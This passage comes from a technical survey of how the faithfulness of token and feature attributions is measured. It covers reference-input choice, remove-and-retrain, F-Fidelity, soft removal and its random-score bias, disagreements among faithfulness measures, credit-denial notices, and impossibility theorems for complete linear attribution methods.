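However, accuracy is only a rough guide to familiarity. An operator can also preserve accuracy by leaving clues such as sentence length, and plausible replacements can reduce it by pointing to the wrong label. The experiment does show that the choice of operator alone can change a model's results by several points, and the ICE study also found differences between operators.

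### How the reference input can decide which method wins

Research on images shows that the operator can affect attribution methods unequally, changing their order as well as their scores. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied the deletion metric to more than 15 attribution methods for one image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They varied only what replaced the removed pixels, using options such as zeros, the average colour, random noise or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

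The choice of perturbation can reverse the ranking of features even in a linear model. Suppose f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the output is 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ matters more. Adding a random number ξ to a feature instead changes the output by 2ξ for x₁ and by ξ for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Input×gradient gives scores of 2 and 3, which match the effects in the first test, while the gradient alone gives 2 and 1, which match the relative sizes of the effects in the second.

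Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. When the replacement is zero, input×gradient, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all produce the best possible deletion order. When the replacement is added noise, the best order depends only on the model's weights, so methods that multiply by the input can get the order wrong. Each order is correct for its own test because the two tests measure the effects of different changes to the input.

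Insertion rankings were more stable, but they may only show which methods most quickly make the altered image resemble the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

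They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic. The replacements that most reduced the model's logits also pushed images furthest from the training data. With most replacements, the model still confidently predicted a class when none of the original image remained. Generating a realistic background does not solve this. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the missing snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing an image that brings the activations before the model's last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but each model needs its own image.

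*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows that deleting or blurring randomly chosen pixels can change an image classifier's prediction even when most of the picture is still visible. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first among attribution methods whether pixels were deleted, blurred or replaced with average colours. When an image generator instead redrew the important regions to look like the model's second choice of class, GradCAM or FullGrad ranked first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from scattered damage to the image.

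This test is also biased, because drawing the rival class adds evidence for that class as well as removing evidence for the original. Its rankings agreed better with human preferences, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that supports the plausibility of the methods it ranked highest, not their faithfulness.

These results carry over to text only in part. The image rankings do not transfer, because words and pixels are removed in different ways. For example, deleting a word shortens the text, while removing pixels leaves the image the same size. The linear proof is also weaker for text. If a classifier adds up the word embeddings and applies the same weights w at every position, replacing the embedding eᵢ with a reference vector r lowers the score by w·eᵢ − w·r. The second term is the same for every word, so changing r shifts all the drops equally and does not change their order. Changing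 r would still affect measures such as infidelity, which use the values of the drops.

Transformers combine information across words and treat positions differently, so the ranking of methods may depend on the operator, and each study needs to test whether it does. A ranking that holds under both deletion and masking is better evidence than one obtained with either alone.

### Retraining the model after removal

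Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered inputs familiar by training on them. Their procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every input in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each input, say 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

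A large fall in accuracy means the removed features contained information that the new model could not get from the remaining features. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each attribution method and removal level.

ROAR takes a lot of compute because it retrains the model after removing inputs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used it to compare eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each, which required training 120 models. Doing this on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. For language models with billions of parameters, 120 training runs would exceed almost any evaluation budget.

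A fall in accuracy is also easier to interpret than the lack of one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features have been removed, so redundant words can mask each other's importance, as they do in leave-one-out.

The positions of the gaps can also reveal the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model new cues. Suppose an attribution method tends to pick the last word of negative reviews and the first word of positive ones. A model retrained without those words could infer the label from the position of the gap. Its accuracy would then stay high, and a good attribution would look poor.

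Another weakness of ROAR is that blurry attribution maps tend to score better, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023) observed on three image datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. When they processed finished maps without using the model or the data, the ROAR score often improved, and they traced the improvement to this bias. Such processing cannot add information about how the model decides, so a better ROAR score is not enough to show that an attribution reveals more about the model. Smoothing scores across neighbouring words might have a similar effect on text, but their experiments cover only images.

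### Fine-tuning on randomly masked inputs

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid much of the computation and the leakage by removing elements at random. They fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs missing up to a fixed share β of their elements, and use that copy to test every attribution method. Because no attribution influenced which elements were removed, their positions cannot reveal the label.

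The test itself also stays within the range that the copy has practised on. For a text of n tokens and a rationale of s tokens, the researcher removes a random part of the rationale:

number removed = min(α × s, β × n)

Here α is the share of the rationale that the researcher would like to remove. If an input has 100 tokens and a rationale of 20, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the researcher would like to remove 16 tokens (0.8 × 20), but the limit is 10 (0.1 × 100). The researcher removes 10 of the 20 rationale tokens at random, repeats this with other random selections, and averages the loss of accuracy. A second measure removes tokens outside the rationale under the same limit.

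The limit could also help researchers choose k, which ordinary comprehensiveness leaves up to them. Suppose that only 15 tokens matter and the attribution ranks them correctly. Once the rationale grows beyond 15 tokens, some of the 10 removals fall on irrelevant tokens and the effect shrinks. Zheng and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that the rationale size at which the effect starts to shrink can reveal how many tokens belong to the most influential group.

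To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to attributions from established methods. A good faithfulness measure should rank the noisier versions lower. When important features are removed, a perfect ranking has a correlation of −1 on their scale. With GradCAM explanations of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, so both almost reversed the correct order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

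On text, F-Fidelity had almost no room to improve on plain removal. With a small recurrent network on SST-2 and BoolQ, the average correlations for both methods were between −0.99 and −1.00. The test was fairly easy, since the noise increased in steps of 20 percentage points, and it could have missed smaller errors. Even so, the large improvements on images are no reason to expect similar ones on text.

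In a related remedy, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between operators.

It also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. The table shows results for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that does best on the measure.

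| Method | Sufficiency, standard model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, standard model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

For the standard model, random search found fragments that left it slightly more confident than the full text did. The model trained on gaps was 15 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full text. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because fragments that push its confidence to an extreme are then easier to find. Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency with the standard model, but not with the model trained on gaps. The researchers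 computed new explanations for the second model, so this change may come partly from the explanations and not only from the test.

### Whether these tests still concern the original model

ROAR and F-Fidelity both measure the behaviour of a model other than the one that produced the prediction. For the classifier that learned to treat "festival" as praise, a faithful attribution would rank that word highest. ROAR would then remove the word from every review and train a new model, which could learn from "superb" and "dull" instead. The new model might be almost as accurate as the original, in which case the faithful attribution would get a poor score. F-Fidelity's fine-tuning on text with random gaps could cause a milder version of the same problem by teaching the model to rely on several words in case one is missing.

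A fall in accuracy under ROAR shows that the attribution found information that matters for the task, but this is evidence about the dataset. It would establish faithfulness only if the original model used the same information. ROAR also evaluates a large set of explanations together, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether a particular explanation is right.

F-Fidelity is easier to defend, because the copy starts from the original weights and is the same for every attribution method. Its success on the noisy image attributions also suggests that the copy often retains what matters in the original. Checking that the two models give similar outputs on complete texts could strengthen this case, although they could do so and still rely on different words.

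Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by having developers deploy the model trained on text with missing tokens, so that the test applies to the deployed model and to individual predictions. This works for a developer who accepts the small loss of accuracy, but not for an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

### Models that have seen missing tokens from the start

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that a faithful attribution must predict the effect of changing the input, and that the change must be of a kind that appeared in training. Ordinary removal tests check the first condition but often violate the second, so Madsen and colleagues address the problem during pretraining.

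Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, learns by filling in masked text. For each block of text, training draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens on average, and teaches the model to restore them. The mask token comes to represent a position whose content is unknown. Replacing words with it therefore produces inputs like those used in training, whether one word is missing or most of them are.

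Integrated gradients is used to attribute the model's outputs, with the mask token's embedding as the reference input. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from this embedding to the real word's embedding as familiar to the model from training. Strictly, this is true only of the two endpoints, because the model is trained on words and masks, never on embeddings between them, and integrated gradients computes gradients at these intermediate points. Replacing the word with a mask and comparing the outputs would fit their condition better.

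The approach requires training a language model from scratch. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens and came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model also has a component that links its outputs to human-readable concepts, so these figures don't show how much masking alone reduces performance. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track all concern those concepts, so the case for the model's token attributions rests more on its training design than on measured faithfulness.

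### Soft removal

Soft removal changes how the attribution determines what to remove, without changing the model. Zhao and Aletras (2023) introduced it in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* so that the attribution scores themselves would matter, not only which tokens reach the top k. Huang and Chan examine two measures from a later adaptation for text generation, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness.

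Soft-NS and Soft-NC both need scores that have first been put between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero, so a token with a score of 0.8 is kept in about 80% of random draws. Soft-NC uses a probability of one minus the score, so the same token is kept in about 20%.

The researcher then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change. The measure of difference is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

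H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √[ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² ]

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. Finally, the researcher divides by H₀, the distance between the original output and the output for an input consisting entirely of zeros:

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

H_keep is the distance after mostly keeping the important tokens and H_remove the distance after mostly removing them. Higher is better for both measures.

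Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "positive" and "negative", with these invented probabilities:

| Input | "positive" | "negative" | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0.50 | 0.50 | H₀ = 0.325 |
| Important tokens mostly kept | 0.85 | 0.15 | H_keep = 0.054 |
| Important tokens mostly removed | 0.40 | 0.60 | H_remove = 0.394 |

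Soft-NS is (0.325 − 0.054)/0.325 = 0.83 and Soft-NC is 0.394/0.325 = 1.21. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because removing some words may change the output more than removing all of them. Because H₀ is the denominator, the model's output for an all-zero input affects every score, and a small H₀ can make Soft-NC very large.

Soft removal is meant to reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But in the version that Huang and Chan describe, each random draw still leaves some embeddings intact and sets others to zero, so the removal is soft only when averaged over draws. They acknowledge that the inputs from these draws may differ from natural text.

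### Why random scores could win

Huang and Chan found a more basic flaw. If each token survives with a probability equal to its score, the expected share of surviving tokens is the average score:

expected share kept = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m

A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text than a method that singles out a few words. With more of the text available, the model's output naturally stays closer to the original. The table shows what this did to the unmodified measures for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews:

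| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input×gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

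Value Zeroing zeroes a token's internal representation and measures the effect. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

Random scores kept about 80 words and reached 0.132 on Soft-NS, while the gradient methods kept 18 to 21 and reached roughly 0.087. Random scores contain no information about the model, so they can hardly be more faithful. Grad-ELLM benefited in the same way, so its first place in this table is weak evidence in its favour. Random scores had no such advantage on Soft-NC.

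Dividing by the result for random scores does not solve the problem. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports soft scores this way, so values above 1 are better than random. On the IMDb results, DeepLIFT's Soft-NS would be 0.087/0.132 = 0.66, which would look worse than random largely because DeepLIFT kept a quarter as many words.

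### Keeping the same share of every text

Huang and Chan's remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. They raise each score to a power α and choose α so that the average comes out right:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

For a score strictly between 0 and 1, the result approaches 1 as α goes to zero and falls steadily towards 0 as α grows. The average does the same, so exactly one α produces any given π between 0 and 1, and repeatedly halving the search interval will find it. The change doesn't affect the ranking of the tokens.

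Suppose that two methods score a text of four tokens as follows, and that π is 0.4:

| | Original scores | Average | α | Adjusted scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Method B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.4 |

Before the adjustment, A keeps 0.88 tokens on average and B keeps 2.4. Afterwards both keep 1.6 on average, so any difference in the result must come from which tokens each is more likely to keep, and by how much.

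A score of exactly zero stays at zero for every positive α. If a method gives 70% of the tokens a score of zero, it can keep at most 30% of the text for any positive α. Very sparse attributions therefore need a small correction before the comparison can cover every π.

The adjusted measures are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan computed them for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaged 15 random draws at each value, and took the area under the resulting curve.

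### Results with the corrected measures

The main comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. The scores below are averages over all five datasets, and higher is better for every score. ReAGent, which was not in the IMDb comparison above, estimates importance by replacing words with suggestions from a second language model.

| Attribution method | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
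|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input×gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Gradient size | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
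| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

The correction worked as intended on π-Soft-NS, where random scores fell to last place for both models. The gradient methods, attention and Value Zeroing scored too closely for any to stand out.

Random scores remained competitive on π-Soft-NC. For Llama they did better than attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on average, and for Mistral they did better than input×gradient and gradient size. On SST-2 with Mistral they ranked first of the nine methods, with 0.466 against 0.458 for ReAGent, 0.435 for integrated gradients and 0.431 for Grad-ELLM. The pattern was similar for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where random scores averaged 0.377, ahead of DeepLIFT, input×gradient and integrated gradients.

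Huang and Chan argue that their measures do not simply reward spreading importance over many words, because random scores are the most evenly spread and perform poorly. This is true of π-Soft-NS but not of π-Soft-NC. They also find that real methods tend to beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. Either the model needs much of the surrounding text to do the task at all, or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order, and the experiment does not show which.

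Random removal may also score well because it damages the sentence. Fixing π controls how many embeddings become zero but not which ones, and π-Soft-NC counts any change in the output as a success. Zeroing scattered function words could therefore change the output as much as zeroing the decisive adjective.

Part of this disturbance could come from attention moving to other words, so Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. Random scores still came third on SST-2 with Mistral, at 1.031, behind ReAGent and Grad-ELLM and far ahead of the attention method at 0.711, so shifting attention does not fully explain the disturbance.

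Grad-ELLM's first place on average π-Soft-NC is also less secure than it looks. For Llama, BoolQ dominates the average because its scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on all the other datasets are below 1. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead with about 0.57, and Grad-ELLM has 0.55. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset using these same measures, whereas most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

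## Why faithfulness measures rank explanations differently

Two faithfulness measures can disagree about an explanation even when removing tokens has no side effects. The simplest cause is redundancy. When a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either word alone is enough for the model to predict the label, a rationale that includes only one of them has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness.

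### A complete reversal

Redundancy can also put two rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "superb, not boring" and gives these invented probabilities:

| Words the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not boring | 0.90 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| not boring | 0.90 |
| not | 0.60 |
| superb, boring | 0.70 |

The rationales "superb" and "not" then compare as follows:

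| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 |
| not | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it is enough on its own to produce the label. It scores lower on comprehensiveness because "not boring" still produces the label when "superb" is removed. "Not" is weak evidence alone, but it scores higher on comprehensiveness because without it "boring" counts as negative evidence. Running the classifier again would produce the same five probabilities, so the two measures would still disagree.

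Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they strictly rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the reversals do not depend on a word like "boring", which can raise the score in one context and lower it in another.

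The example has four features. Rescaled to probabilities, the model outputs 1.00 when all four are present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers this by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three attributions score as follows, with the two highest-scoring features as the rationale:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
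|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different attribution ranks first on each measure. The scores in the top row have zero infidelity because the test removes one feature at a time and the scores exactly match the four resulting drops in output. They also produce the worst rationale on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone yield an output of only 0.05.

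Two measures are non-equivalent if their rankings reverse even once, so the proof does not show how often their rankings differ for real models. Sarpong and Commey cite tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly.

### Three choices inside every measure

To locate the source of these disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write each measure in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

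Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for the output in question. The formula has three parts to fill in:

- ν determines which altered inputs the researcher compares with x. Each comparison is one ω.
- ℓ assesses the model's response to each altered input, with larger values counting in the explanation's favour.
- 𝒜 combines these assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

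Comprehensiveness uses a single altered input, the text without the rationale, and measures the drop in score, so there is nothing to average. For faithfulness correlation, ν chooses subsets at random, ℓ pairs each observed drop with the predicted one, and 𝒜 computes the correlation between the observed and predicted drops.

Some restrictions keep the three parts separate. The choice of altered inputs may not depend on further runs of the model, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Raising any assessment must not lower the total. These restrictions exclude ROAR from the common form because it trains a new model.

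A measure rewritten in this form must also rank explanations of each output in the same order as the original. It may differ from the original only by a positive scaling factor and a constant, neither of which depends on the explanation. Edin and colleagues' normalized AOPC is therefore equivalent to ordinary AOPC for any single input, because its upper and lower limits depend on the model and the input but not on the attribution.

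Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures this way:

| Group | Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations | Change close to the predicted one | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets replaced | Drops that track the summed scores | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large drop | One comparison |
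| Dependence | AOPC | Top features removed in steps | Large drop | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Top features perturbed | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | High remaining score | One comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion area | Top features restored in steps | High score | Mean |
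| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Other features perturbed | Small change in either direction | Mean |

Measures within a group can also disagree, because they can score the same altered inputs differently. In the earlier review, removing "drags" and "but" gave a comprehensiveness of −0.05. If removing "the" and "is" gives 0.02, then "the" and "is" rank higher on comprehensiveness. By absolute change, which the prediction gaps use, "drags" and "but" rank higher, with 0.05 against 0.02.

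### What an explanation claims

Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so checking it requires knowing what an explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is ambiguous for rationales and attributions. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to support it. An attribution can be a set of predictions about how the score will change, a ranking of tokens, or a selection of the top few. Calling an explanation "faithful" is therefore incomplete without specifying the claim, the alternatives it covers and how strictly it must hold.

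In the example, "superb" is a faithful rationale if the claim is that this word is enough, but not if the claim is that the classifier needed it. Once the claim is fixed, the five probabilities determine whether the rationale is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already reached a similar view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), which calls the usual requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete. Their main case is a type of model with two components, a selector that highlights some words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers generally accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could choose the label itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, much as the positions of the gaps can reveal the label in ROAR, and a reader would then learn nothing from the highlighted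 words about the reason for the label.

To see whether this could happen, they tried to recover the models' decisions from the positions of the highlights, with all the words hidden. On IMDb film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the accuracy was 69% for one model and 54% for another. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the models' design prevents it. Their solution requires an explanation to be faithful to the process that people will take it to describe.

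If faithfulness depends on a claim, a researcher whose method does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness could decide afterwards that the method was only meant to find sufficient words. The argument therefore helps an evaluator only if researchers choose the claim before seeing the results and have a reason for their choice. Shanklin and colleagues look for such reasons in the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

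### The case of credit-denial notices

Their test case comes from US lending law. A creditor that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A 2026 change to the regulation kept the notice requirement.

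Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in the notice when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They then use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice lists the k factors with the largest shares.

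Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation:

Faith(N) = corr over D of ( s(x) − s(x with D replaced) , |N ∩ D| / k )

N is the set of factors in the notice, D is a random group of factors that take their values from the reference profile, and s is the log-odds of default. A notice scores well if the predicted risk tends to fall more when D contains more of the notice's factors. The groups are not equally likely. With four factors, for example, each single factor and each group of three is twice as likely as each pair. The choice of reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together both need justification.

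Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an applicant who only just qualifies is the better reference profile in this setting. A notice explains why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short, and a barely approved profile does this better than an excellent one. The official interpretation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

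The legal part of this argument is weaker than the rest, because the official interpretation also accepts comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants, and it requires neither method. The rules permit the barely approved profile, but the main reason to favour it is the purpose of the notice.

How to attribute joint effects remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than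 correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The same numbers can support three different notices, depending on how one scores them:

| Factors in the notice | Average Shapley value | Average drop when each is replaced alone | Drop when both are replaced (comprehensiveness) | Drop when only these two remain (sufficiency, lower is better) |
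|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | 2.75 | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| History, credit use | 2.0 | **4.0** | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, delinquency | 2.5 | 3.5 | **7.0** | 6.5 |

To learn which two corrections would help most, an applicant needs the last notice. Replacing history with credit use in that notice, or credit use with history, doesn't change any of the figures.

Correcting factors one at a time can also mislead. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is held responsible, although together they cause all of it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a defensible way to divide responsibility for the score, but that someone who uses them to choose reasons still has to show that this serves the applicant. They leave the other two parts of the measure, the assessment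 and the aggregation, for future work.

One of the two choices remains unsettled even in this case, where there is a regulation, an official commentary and a stated purpose. A researcher who computes token attributions for a sentiment classifier usually has none of these, and there is no obvious equivalent among sentences of an applicant who barely qualifies.

### Measurement error and competing concepts

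Shanklin and colleagues consider two other explanations for the disagreement. One is measurement error, which would mean that all the measures estimate the same quantity imperfectly. They reply that the rewritten measures define different quantities. The example of "superb, not boring" supports them, since the rankings conflict even though the probabilities are exact, so better estimates would not make the two measures agree.

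Measurement error can still explain part of the disagreement between published results. If a researcher wants to know how a classifier would behave without any information about a word, deleting the word and masking it are both imperfect ways to find out, and the difference between their results is error. In the lending case, by contrast, changing the reference profile changes the question being answered. Shanklin and colleagues accept that results from different references can differ for either reason.

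Researchers may instead hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness, and so disagree about which facts make an explanation accurate. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share a standard, because each one judges an explanation by the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. But their common form includes only measures that work this way, so the agreement is partly a result of how they selected the measures. They limit their conclusion to measures of this kind, and researchers do disagree about the concept of faithfulness when other kinds are considered.

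Faithfulness measures can differ in whether they require an explanation to match a model's behaviour or its internal workings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates research that studies only a model's inputs and outputs from research that examines its activations and parameters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this distinction to faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), explanations computed after training are typically designed to be only behaviourally faithful.

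Two imaginary classifiers both label a review positive if it contains any word of praise. One reads from the left and the other from the right, and each stops at the first such word it finds. Given "superb and wonderful", the first stops at "superb" and the second at "wonderful". Their outputs are identical for every possible text, so all eight measures in the table give any particular attribution the same score for both, even though someone interested in the internal process would want a different explanation for each.

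Sundararajan and colleagues explicitly chose the behavioural side. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes their axiom of implementation invariance as requiring identical attributions for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of a model's true reasoning process, which seems to refer to its internals. But they also find that much of the literature uses the working assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they leave its validity for later discussion. The two classifiers violate this assumption.

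The behavioural concept of faithfulness is the more practical one for token attributions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition does not apply to them directly, because a list of scores has no intermediate steps to compare with a model's activations. A high faithfulness score therefore supports a claim about how the output responds to changes in the text. An evaluator who wants to know how the model arrived at the output needs another kind of explanation.

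### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Even within the behavioural concept, users can draw conclusions that the scores do not support. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference input, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

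The problem already appears with one feature t, a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 2. Take two models:

g(t) = t

h(t) = 3t up to t = 1, and 4 − t from there on

Both models output 0 at the reference and 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for both. But a small increase in t raises the output of g and lowers the output of h, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which will happen. If the user answers "it will rise" with probability p whenever the score is 2, the answer is right for g with probability p and for h with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so the user's average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

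A score of zero is no more reliable. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at t = 2, the feature gets the same score as it would in a model that ignores it completely, even though the output is changing at t = 2.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that the score takes the same form when a model has many inputs but uses only one. Completeness, combined with a rule that unused features score zero, determines the attribution. Linearity extends this result to sums of such models, so one can change how the model responds to each feature near the input without changing that feature's score.

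The theorem generalizes the example when the features are continuous and the set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like h. Neural networks easily meet this second condition. The reference must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question, because otherwise completeness would limit what the model could do there. For SHAP, the result covers the version that fills in absent features from a reference distribution without regard to the features still present.

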